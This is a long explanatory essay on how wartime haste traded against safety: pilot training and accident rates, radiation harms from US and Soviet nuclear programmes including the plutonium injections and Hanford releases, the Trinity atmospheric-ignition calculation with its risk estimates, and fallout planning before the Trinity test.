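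Germany and Japan cut training much further. A new German fighter pilot had roughly 240 flying hours early in the war but only about 110 in its last year, when a new American pilot had closer to 400. Germany was short of fuel and had sent instructors and training aircraft to the front. In the first half of 1943, it lost about as many fighters to accidents and other non-combat causes as in combat. Japanese navy pilots had typically flown several hundred hours when the war began, while many of those who joined late had around 100. On one day of the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, Japan lost around 300 aircraft and the United States about 30. Poor pilot training was a large part of the reason, along with American radar and better American fighters.

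Beginners from the short courses died quickly, so the air force needed replacements sooner and shortened the courses again. Each cut put more pilots in the air that month but left fewer good ones later.

### Fewer accidents without stopping production

The Army Air Forces flew about two and a half times as many hours in the United States in 1944 as in 1942, but had 37% fewer accidents per hour. At the 1942 rate, the flying done in 1944 would have led to about 25,000 accidents instead of 16,128. Deaths per hour fell by less than a fifth.

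The flying safety office collected accident reports and calculated accident rates for each type of aircraft. In 1942 the B-26 had three times as many accidents per hour flown as the B-17, although their totals were similar, at 165 and 146. Investigators also looked for causes that were easy to remove. When they found that crews did not understand the B-26's hydraulic system, its manufacturer, Martin, put instruction cards in the cockpit.

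The written checklist predated the war. In 1935 the first B-17 crashed because its crew had taken off with the tail controls still locked, and the Army cut its planned purchase from 65 aircraft to 13. Pilots then wrote checklists for take-off and landing so that safety no longer depended on one person's memory. During the war these lists became a routine part of training.

In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied why B-17 pilots sometimes retracted the wheels instead of the wing flaps after landing. The Army had treated this as pilot error. Chapanis noticed that the two controls were next to each other and felt the same. He suggested putting a small wheel on the landing gear control and a wedge on the flap control, so that a tired pilot could tell them apart by touch. Designers still use controls shaped this way.

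Nobody can say how much each of these measures contributed, because pilots were also gaining experience and manufacturers were correcting faults in the aircraft. But the rates fell for all the main bombers, so replacing dangerous types with safer ones cannot fully explain the improvement. Most of the measures took little or no time away from production.

### Haste against delay

Delay would also have led to deaths. More than 100,000 Americans died in the war against Japan, an average of about 75 a day. At that rate, if having the B-29 early shortened the war by at least a week, it saved more Americans than the 461 people killed in B-29 accidents inside the United States. Including accidents overseas would increase the time needed. Whether the B-29 shortened the war is disputed, since the naval blockade and the Soviet attack also pushed Japan towards surrender. The calculation also leaves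 out the hundreds of thousands of Japanese civilians the bombing killed.

This is a good argument for ordering the B-29 early. It is a much weaker excuse for the faulty valves, or for the flights that continued after an engine fire, because better quality control at Wright would probably have brought the B-29 into service sooner. It is harder to judge whether the Army should have stopped the B-26 production line in September 1941 to fit the longer wing. Stopping would have left the Army short of bombers just as it entered the war, but it could have kept the short-winged aircraft away from its least experienced pilots.

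The trade-off between speed and safety was hardest to escape in training, because each extra month a pilot spent in school was a month away from the front. The United States could train its pilots for longer because it had plenty of fuel and its schools were out of the enemy's reach. By 1944 Germany had neither advantage, and longer courses would have left it with even fewer pilots to fight the bombers already attacking it.

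## What radiation hazards did nuclear weapons workers and their neighbours bear?

Radiation could take decades to kill the people who made nuclear weapons. When the United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, the project's doctors already knew a good deal about this danger from two earlier groups of victims.

Many of the first people to work with X-rays had suffered burns, lost fingers and developed skin cancers. A monument put up in Hamburg in 1936 listed 169 people who had died from X-rays or radium. Workers who painted watch dials with radium paint shaped their brushes with their lips, and a few pounds of radium led to dozens of deaths. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, many of these workers developed a disease that destroyed the jaw, and some developed bone cancer.

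### The tolerance dose

In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated how much radiation the staff of several X-ray departments received. Since they seemed healthy, he proposed a limit of 6 R a month, or 0.2 R a day. The monthly figure was one hundredth of the dose that reddens skin, about 600 R. In 1934 an American advisory committee settled on a tolerance dose of 0.1 R a day, which the Manhattan Project later adopted. This limit was a sensible guess, but the apparent health of a few people could not show whether they would develop cancer twenty years later.

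A worker who received 0.1 R a day for 300 days would have had 30 R in a year, or about 0.3 Sv, six times today's limit. The risk estimate given earlier implies that each such year would cause about three cancers per 100 workers. Most workers received far less. The project's health staff monitored them with film badges and pocket meters, and moved people who were getting too much. The largest study of nuclear workers covers about 310,000 people in the United States, Britain and France, including workers at American weapons plants. Its 2023 results show deaths from solid cancers rising by 52% per gray, a unit of absorbed radiation that equals one sievert for gamma rays. The average worker in the study received about 0.02 gray over a career, which implies an increase of about 1% in those deaths.

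Plutonium needed its own limit. This metal, which reactors make from uranium, does little harm outside the body but can stay in the bones for decades. In January 1944 Glenn Seaborg, one of its discoverers, warned Robert Stone, the project's health director in Chicago, that even a milligram in the body might be very harmful. Studies on rats began the next month, while the project still had only tiny amounts of plutonium. This timely safety check ran alongside the other work without delaying it.

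The project derived its first plutonium limit from the existing limit for radium. Just before the war, a committee had set the limit for radium in the body at 0.1 micrograms, a level its chairman said the members would accept for their own wives and daughters. Gram for gram, plutonium decays about a sixteenth as fast as radium, and radium's decay products also emit radiation, so the project calculated that 5 micrograms of plutonium would deliver about as much energy as the permitted amount of radium.

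Animal tests then suggested that plutonium settles in a more sensitive part of the bone than radium does. In spring 1945 the Los Alamos chemist Wright Langham backed a limit of 1 microgram, which he thought left "a relatively small chance of poisoning someone". In 1949 American, British and Canadian experts cut the limit to 0.1 micrograms, because plutonium had proved up to fifteen times as toxic as radium in animals. Langham objected that this might add millions of dollars to the cost of new laboratories, and that short-term poisoning was a poor guide to long-term harm. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, settled on 0.5 micrograms in January 1950. There was a scientific calculation behind the new figure, but nobody took minutes of the meeting, so it is hard to tell how much the cost influenced the decision.

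Doctors followed 26 of the Los Alamos workers who had taken in the most plutonium. By the end of 1994, seven had died, compared with the 16 expected from national death rates. One of the seven died of bone cancer, which is rare. A group of 26 is too small to rule out a moderate risk, but the project clearly avoided a repeat of the dial painters' disaster.

### Plutonium injections

A limit on plutonium in the body was little use without a way to measure how much a worker had absorbed. In August 1944 a vial holding Los Alamos's entire supply, 10 milligrams, burst in front of the chemist Don Mastick, who swallowed some of it. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped Mastick's stomach but could not tell how much plutonium remained inside him. By March 1945, urine samples suggested that some workers had near or above 1 microgram in their bodies. To interpret such samples, doctors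 had to know what share of a dose the body excretes, and the surest way to find out was to give someone a known amount of plutonium.

Doctors injected the eighteen hospital patients mentioned earlier for this purpose, eleven at the University of Rochester, three each at the Universities of Chicago and California, and one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The results led to a method of monitoring workers that is still used with small changes.

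The first patient was Ebb Cade, a 53-year-old Black man in hospital at Oak Ridge with broken bones after a car accident. A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado says doctors delayed treating his injuries to take bone samples, and also pulled out 15 of his teeth. His dose of 4.7 micrograms was just under the limit at the time. The atlas describes it as nearly five times the permitted maximum, which is true of the limit adopted a few weeks later. He died of heart failure eight years later.

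The investigators tried to avoid causing cancer by choosing patients who would die of something else before the plutonium could harm them. All three patients in Chicago, where the doses were highest, seem to have been terminally ill. Selection elsewhere was much less careful. Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments records describe a Rochester patient with mild hepatitis and malnutrition, who apparently improved with food and rest, and another who lived until 1984. Doctors in California injected Albert Stevens believing he had stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and lived another twenty years. They also injected Simeon Shaw, a four-year-old boy who had come from Australia for bone cancer treatment.

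When the Atomic Energy Commission investigated in 1974, it found charts for only sixteen of the patients. Only one chart recorded consent, from a patient injected after the commission began requiring it in 1947. In 1973, officials had also hidden the purpose of follow-up examinations from surviving patients. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged the injections unethical. It accepted that security might have required hiding the name of the substance, but not the existence of the experiment. It also found that the commission had kept the injections secret because of concerns about legal liability and public reaction, not national security.

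Fifteen of the eighteen injections took place after Japan had surrendered. The war can explain why the research began in a hurry, but the doctors had time to ask most of these patients for their consent.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

A piece of plutonium or uranium is critical when each splitting atom causes, on average, one more to split, so the chain reaction keeps going. Bomb designers could not calculate precisely enough how much metal this takes, so they built up assemblies step by step while counting neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction. Surrounding the metal with a material that reflects neutrons back into it reduces the amount needed.

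*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes two early warnings. In February 1945 an experiment released far more energy than usual and blistered the uranium. In June, water leaked into a box holding 35 kilograms of uranium and set off a chain reaction that exposed people to nonfatal doses of radiation. The laboratory used the same uranium again three days later. Nobody at the time classed either event as a criticality accident.

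On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere late at night, with only a guard nearby. His counters indicated that the next brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he drew the brick back, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the assembly. He pushed it off but received about 510 rem (5.1 Sv) and died 28 days later.

Nine months later, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same sphere, enclosed in two half-shells of beryllium. Seven other people were in the room. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, the upper shell was resting on the tip of a screwdriver when it slipped. An eyewitness quoted in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* remembered Slotin using the screwdriver to remove the spacers between the shells. In both accounts, the gap between the shells depended on a screwdriver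 in his hand. Estimates of his dose range from about 800 to 2,100 rem, and he died nine days later.

The same laboratory already had a safer method. In some experiments with uranium hydride in 1944 and 1945, a machine raised the lower part of the assembly into the upper part and shut the reaction down automatically if the neutron count rose too high. If something failed, gravity would pull the pieces apart, whereas Daghlian and Slotin worked from above, where gravity brought the pieces together.

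Hutchinson and colleagues point out that thousands of soldiers were dying each day in 1945 and that the experiments were new to everyone. This is a fair defence of the work done before the first bombs, but a much weaker one of the experiments that killed Daghlian and Slotin. Japan had announced its surrender about a week before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin died in peacetime. In a letter to a friend, Slotin's colleague Philip Morrison called Slotin's experiment the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment", which suggests that working quickly by hand had become a habit.

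After Slotin's death the laboratory moved such experiments to a separate site and ran them by remote control, with written procedures and two independent safety devices on each assembly. In February 1951 one of these experiments went wrong and produced about thirty times as many fissions as Slotin's, but nobody received any radiation.

### Iodine from Hanford

The Hanford plant in Washington state made plutonium in reactors and then dissolved the used fuel in acid to extract it. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so operators could get rid of most of it by leaving the fuel to cool first. After *t* days, the fraction left is 2 to the power of −*t*/8:

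| Days of cooling | Iodine-131 left | Compared with 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 609 times as much |
| 35 | 4.8% | 117 times as much |
| 60 | 0.55% | 13 times as much |
| 90 | 0.04% | – |

Dissolving fuel 55 days early therefore releases about 117 times as much iodine. On the worst wartime days, Hanford's fuel had probably cooled for about 40 days. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reports that by 1949 daily releases were a thousandth of their wartime peak, cooling times of 90 to 100 days were common, and new filters removed about 90% of the iodine. The filters account for a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of 100 corresponds to about 53 days of extra cooling. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, from a review of research on the Hanford releases, puts the wartime cooling time at "only a few days", which cannot have been typical.

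Hanford released about 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947, including roughly 555,000 in 1945, 96,000 in 1946 and 32,000 in 1947. *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases*, a page by the US agency for toxic substances (ATSDR), gives a total of 740,000 curies, so all releases after 1947 together added much less.

Cutting 53 days from the cooling time delivered the first plutonium 53 days sooner, which mattered during the war. But it did not increase weekly output after that, because the reactors still supplied fuel at the same rate. After the war, Hanford could have returned to long cooling with a single gap in deliveries of less than two months. It took much longer than that to reduce its releases. In 1947 an advisory panel told the Atomic Energy Commission that the risks justified in wartime were "no longer appropriate".

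Hanford's health staff knew from the start that iodine was the most urgent problem, and tried to dissolve fuel when the wind would disperse the gas. They did not yet know that most of the dose would reach people through milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Young children in the nearest counties received the highest doses. The later reconstruction estimated that an infant in the worst-hit area who drank milk from a family cow received a thyroid dose of about 235 rad, with a range of 54 to 870.

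The neighbours were told nothing about the radiation hazards. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, refused even a practice evacuation of the construction camp because it would have broken secrecy. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, visited farms with two security agents. He posed as an agriculture official testing the health of livestock with a new instrument, but he was measuring iodine in the animals' thyroids, and he noted the high readings when the farmers were not looking.

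Researchers in Seattle later examined 3,440 people who had been young children near Hanford during the releases. They found that thyroid disease was no more common among people with higher estimated doses. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the dose estimates are uncertain enough that the study could have missed a small one.

### The Green Run

On the night of 2 December 1949, staff at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting plutonium plants from the gases they give off. Staff bypassed the filters and dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. Earlier reports put the release at up to about 8,000 curies. A reanalysis for the Technical Steering Panel's Source Term Subcommittee, part of the official study of Hanford's releases, raised this to 11,000, and a document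 found later pointed to about 9,000. The true figure is probably between 3,600 and 14,400 curies.

The plan called for weather that would keep the plume off the ground until it was well diluted. The weather was unsuitable, but the release went ahead. Waiting three days would have lost less than a quarter of the iodine to radioactive decay. The gas lingered near the plant for days, and some vegetation carried 400 times the level thought to injure livestock if it lasted. The gas eventually reached vegetation from northern Washington to southern Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. Jack Healy, a Hanford scientist, said he made the decision himself and recalled no pressure from the Air Force. Another participant, Carl Gamertsfelder, later said staff had not wanted a release in that weather, according to Gizmodo.

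The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found little benefit from the Green Run experiment at Hanford. The Air Force's classified histories do not mention it, and a 1952 manual on detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine measurements instead. The public did not learn of the experiment, which made Hanford notorious, until 1986. It added only about 1% to the iodine released in the peak years, so ordinary production endangered the neighbours much more.

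### Uranium miners

Uranium miners had even less protection. Doctors had known since 1879 that lung cancer was killing miners at Schneeberg in Germany, and by the 1930s many scientists suspected that radon was the cause. When the US Public Health Service began to study American uranium miners in 1950, it gained access to the mines by agreeing not to alarm the men. Its researchers recommended ventilation, but the Atomic Energy Commission maintained that it had no authority over safety in the mines. The Commission was the only buyer of the ore, however, and could have required ventilation in its contracts. The federal government did not set an enforceable limit on radon until 1967.

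Thousands of the uranium miners were Navajo. Howard Billiman's daughter Maggie recalls in *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) that he came home from work covered in yellow dust, which got onto his children and their cooking pots. Billiman, a Second World War veteran, died of stomach cancer in 2001. His family blames uranium for his death and their own illnesses, but nobody can confirm or rule that out in a single family. Congress first offered miners compensation in 1990, and Navajo families are still seeking more.

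The evidence on lung cancer is much clearer. By 1990, white miners in the Public Health Service study had died of it at 5.8 times the expected rate, and Navajo miners at 3.3 times. Few of the Navajo miners smoked much, so smoking cannot explain their deaths. A more recent pooled study of about 118,000 uranium miners from North America and Europe counted nearly 7,800 lung cancer deaths, about 3,700 more than expected, or 1.9 times the expected number.

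Ventilation would have cost money but taken little time, so its two-decade absence looks more like neglect than a shortcut, as does the lack of follow-up for the mustard gas subjects.

### Mayak and the Techa

The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, Mayak, in the Ural Mountains, and started the first reactor there in June 1948. Stalin's government wanted a bomb as soon as possible, and the plant delivered the plutonium for the test of August 1949. In early 1949, leaks forced the staff to empty the reactor. Because the country had so little uranium, they removed the fuel in a way that let them reuse it, which exposed them to a great deal of radiation.

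Mayak's official limit was about 0.1 rem per shift, almost the same as the American tolerance dose. But the average worker at its plutonium extraction plant received about 1 Sv (100 rem) a year in 1950 and 1951, more than three times that limit. Doctors diagnosed more than 1,500 workers with chronic radiation sickness, which they attributed to months or years of high doses. They moved many of the sick to safer jobs, but other workers replaced them.

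Researchers have followed some 26,000 people who started work at Mayak between 1948 and 1982. Their risk of lung, liver and bone cancer rises with the amount of plutonium in their bodies. For a man of 60, each gray of plutonium radiation to the lungs adds about seven times the normal risk of lung cancer. This is some of the best evidence on how plutonium affects people, and it exists because Mayak exposed so many workers so heavily.

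From 1949 to 1956 the plant dumped about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from and used to water their animals. It released about 95% of this between March 1950 and November 1951. By dumping the waste, the plant avoided waiting for more storage tanks. The authorities later moved about 7,500 people away and banned use of the river, but did not explain why.

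Among roughly 30,000 villagers, researchers attributed about 46 of the 1,842 solid cancer deaths (2.5%) to radiation, along with 63% of the much smaller number of leukaemia deaths. Follow-up to 2007 found that the rate of new solid cancers still increased with dose, by about 8% for each 0.1 gray.

Storing the waste in tanks was also dangerous because the waste gives off heat. The cooling of one tank failed, the waste inside dried out, and on 29 September 1957 it exploded with a force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close by, but about 2 million curies drifted across a region with about 270,000 inhabitants. The authorities moved around 1,000 people from the nearest villages within ten days, but took a year and a half to move about 10,000 more. The Soviet government did not publicly admit to the explosion until 1989.

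## How did the bomb's builders conclude that it would not ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, led a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of an atomic bomb to start fusion in a tank of heavy hydrogen. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and can release a great deal of energy. Teller asked whether the same heat might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air. If each patch of burning air heated the next one enough, the fire could spread around the world.

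Oppenheimer was alarmed and took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men discussed the problem at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed more experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller quickly agreed, and so did Oppenheimer on his return. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying.

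Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos. The detailed account available today is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it has not been found, so we cannot tell exactly what the scientists knew when they fired the bomb. Bethe insisted that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test, and the earlier reasoning was probably much the same as in LA-602.

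Few if any people at the test seriously expected the air to burn. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on it to relieve the tension. But the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited.

### Why the fire would go out

Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless the gas is extremely hot and they collide at very high speed. Each fusion can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit of energy used for single particles. The fragments pass this energy to other nuclei and, more slowly, to electrons. The hot electrons emit X-rays, which escape with the energy because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the gas faster than the X-rays cool it.

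LA-602 compares the two rates at each temperature:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1, the gas cools and the fire goes out, but below 1 the gas keeps getting hotter and the fire could spread.

Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose a pessimistic rate. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei fuse every time they touch. In another, they allowed for the electrical repulsion that makes fusion rarer at lower temperatures. They also assumed that all the energy from each fusion stays in the nearby gas, although some would escape.

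Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a passage of the report in which the safety factor falls as the temperature rises, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV (about 116 billion degrees). At that point, the gas would lose 160 units of energy for every 100 that fusion added. The report calls the shrinking margin "disquieting".

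But no bomb comes close to heating the air that much. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature at a few million degrees, less than a ten-thousandth of the level at which the margin became thin. A far larger bomb might heat more air, but the escaping radiation would then cross more hot gas and take extra energy from the electrons in it. LA-602 counts this as a further safety factor.

### Doubts and later measurements

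LA-602 ends by acknowledging a "distant probability", which it could not exclude, that air might burn in some more complicated way. It adds that even a fire that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The estimate of energy loss had some experimental support. Wiescher reports that secret experiments at the University of Notre Dame, which began during the war, confirmed Compton's figures for cooling by radiation. The assumed fusion rate had no experimental support until the early 1950s, when Alexander Zucker built a machine at Oak Ridge to accelerate nitrogen nuclei. This took about nine months, according to Y-12, the plant where he worked. Zucker and his colleague Harry Reynolds then found that the fusion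 rate was too low for ignition to be a credible threat. The rate was also lower than LA-602 had assumed, so the real safety factor was higher.

In 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller also asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles. The group improved the method but reached essentially the same conclusion, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023).

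A magazine article revived the fear in 1975, and the Livermore weapons laboratory ran the problem on modern computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested. The simulation used a fusion rate up to five times higher than if nitrogen nuclei fused every time they touched. The burning still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. A simulated ocean did not sustain burning even when it consisted entirely of heavy water.

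### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *American Weekly* and quoted him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But she also reported that he would have stopped the bomb only if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

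The origin of such a number is unclear. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of disaster and no information from which to derive one. The safety factor of 1.6 describes how fast a gas cools and doesn't measure how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

In 1976 Bethe blamed the figure on Buck, who he said had "completely misunderstood" Compton. But when Kent asked about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. As far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct Buck's account, so he probably said something of the kind. The "Compton constant", a proposed estimate of the risk from AI, was later named after the figure.

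About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an average of 6,900 deaths:

2,300,000,000 × 0.000003 = 6,900

Kent argues that a risk like this is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same number of lives, because sensible policy is averse to large disasters. At the average rate given earlier, 6,900 deaths equal about three months of American losses in the war against Japan. A government that expected the bomb to shorten the war by more than that might have accepted the risk, if it counted only people then alive. But extinction would also have prevented every later generation. Kent roughly estimates that 10¹⁷ people could live over the next billion years, which would raise the average loss to 300 billion lives. Most of the people at risk in 1945 also lived in countries that had no say in the decision.

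For a peacetime comparison, Kent uses British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most about a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing around five people. Applied to a world population of six billion, the same standard would allow a yearly extinction risk of at most about 10⁻¹⁵. Compton's figure is three billion times higher. The peacetime standard is a harsh test for a wartime decision, because delaying the bomb could also have led to many deaths.

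Physicists have also misjudged such risks in peacetime. Reviewers of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, calculated several upper limits on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. They first said that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent wants acceptable limits agreed before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and wants experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

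### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even if a calculation shows no danger, it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can estimate only this, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the overall probability of the catastrophe.

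Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these chances gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on getting them right. *Probing the Improbable* discusses a safety argument for the Brookhaven collider that needed about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the whole argument would have about a 0.3%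 chance of containing an error.

The same formula applies to the Trinity test, though the numbers here are made up. If the physicists' argument was sound, ignition was impossible, so the first half of the formula is zero. With a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of ignition if there was one, the risk would be one in a million, or 2,300 expected deaths. Three in a million is not an absurd guess at how much doubt remained, though no physics calculation could have produced it.

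The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest part to estimate. The physicists had more than one reason to expect safety, and a single mistake was unlikely to undo them all. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954 released about three times the energy its designers had predicted. An error that large in the fusion rate would have wiped out a safety margin of 1.6, but the air would still have been far too cool for the margin to fall that low.

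Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can raise the risk above the report's estimate much more than it can lower it, because an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. They add that their reasoning would not forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Teller, by contrast, had described a specific way for a bomb to set the air on fire.

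They accept that their argument might be wrong too. But even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, the one-in-a-billion estimate in their example rises to about one in ten million. The problem is most obvious with extremely small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on global catastrophic risks. The chance of a mistake in reaching such a figure is vastly greater than the figure.

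### Who checked the answer?

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously and having some of the best physicists examine it. Other teams might have dismissed the idea. Oppenheimer alerted his superior promptly, and the scientists made their first calculations about three years before the test.

Ord criticizes how the scientists checked. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, as outside reviewers would for a typical academic paper. The scientists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have made them too ready to accept a reassuring answer. Ord doubts that a handful of people from one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the check was good enough.

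Ord suggests two remedies that would have been possible even in secret. A second team could have studied the problem independently to see whether it found the same reasons for safety. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining risk was too great. If two teams each had a 1% chance of a serious flaw and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 10,000. The real benefit would have been smaller, because both teams would have relied on the same theory and lacked the same measurements.

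After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. He sounded more certain in 1991, when he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said it had never occurred to him at the test that the air might burn. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject and was playing down how much concern there had been in 1945.

Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher says that during the early tests "people just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", but that these turned out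 to be "pretty good".

In Germany, Hitler heard of a similar worry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had not given a final answer on whether a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler disliked the thought of the Earth turning into a "glowing star", but he already doubted that the research would bring much benefit. Abandoning the American bomb would not have removed the danger because, as Ord points out, a secret German test could have destroyed the world just as easily if Teller's fear had been justified.

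A second team need not have delayed the bomb. A few theorists could have studied the problem while the factories were still producing uranium and plutonium, much as Breit's group did before the hydrogen bomb test. Secrecy is therefore a more likely reason than haste for the lack of a second team. Measuring the fusion rate would have been harder during the war. The experiment might have competed with bomb production, because Zucker's machine used magnets from equipment that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

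## Why was the Trinity test fired with people living downwind?

The bomb's builders had about three years to consider whether it would ignite the atmosphere, but they planned seriously for fallout only in the last weeks before the Trinity test. Fallout is radioactive dust from the cloud of a nuclear explosion. On 16 July 1945, it fell on ranches and villages in New Mexico where no one had been warned.

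The danger was known by March 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, wrote that wind would spread radioactive material from a bomb, probably killing many civilians. They wanted an organisation that could measure the danger area and warn people to keep out, as Tucker and Alvarez recall in *Trinity* (2019).

### The site and the rehearsal

Los Alamos needed a test because the plutonium bomb had a complicated new design, and a dud dropped on Japan could have given the enemy a supply of plutonium. The scientists wanted flat land and clear weather, far from towns but close to the laboratory. They also considered an island off California and sandbars off Texas. General Groves preferred a site in California but would have had to ask General George Patton for it, whom he disliked, according to *The Trinity Test*, part of a study of Los Alamos records for the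 US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). In August 1944 Groves settled on a corner of a bombing range in New Mexico. Carr (2021) says in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that the site was chosen largely because it was near Los Alamos and the Army already had the land. The nearest known homes were at least 12 miles away and the nearest towns 27 to 30.

On 7 May 1945 the test team rehearsed by blowing up 108 tons of ordinary explosive, threaded with tubes of dissolved reactor fuel. They expected about 10% of the radioactivity to stay near the crater, but only 2% did. The rest rose as high as 15,000 feet and dispersed. This was evidence that an explosion could lift more dust than expected, but it could not show where the dust from a bomb nearly 200 times as powerful would land.

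In June two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. They calculated that a person in one of these towns might receive about 22 R within hours, 220 times the daily limit for workers. They suggested covering the ground with crushed rock, concrete and oil to keep the dust down. The planners did not ignore the possibility of fallout, but Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed the warning. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the site would be "measurably exposed".

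### Secrecy, lawsuits and the evacuation rule

When Groves visited Los Alamos in April, his first questions about the test were about legal matters. When Captain James Nolan, a doctor at the laboratory, brought him a plan for monitoring and evacuation, Groves asked whether he was a "Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper publisher. Nolan recalled this years later, and the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, retold it. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract reporters. Colonel Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, eventually persuaded him by pointing to the risk of lawsuits.

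Fear of lawsuits helped the neighbours somewhat, because it led the Army to send people to monitor radiation near them. But the monitors were also there to protect the Army, and were told to keep signed, handwritten notes for use in court. Groves refused to warn anyone beforehand because the danger seemed modest "given the proper weather".

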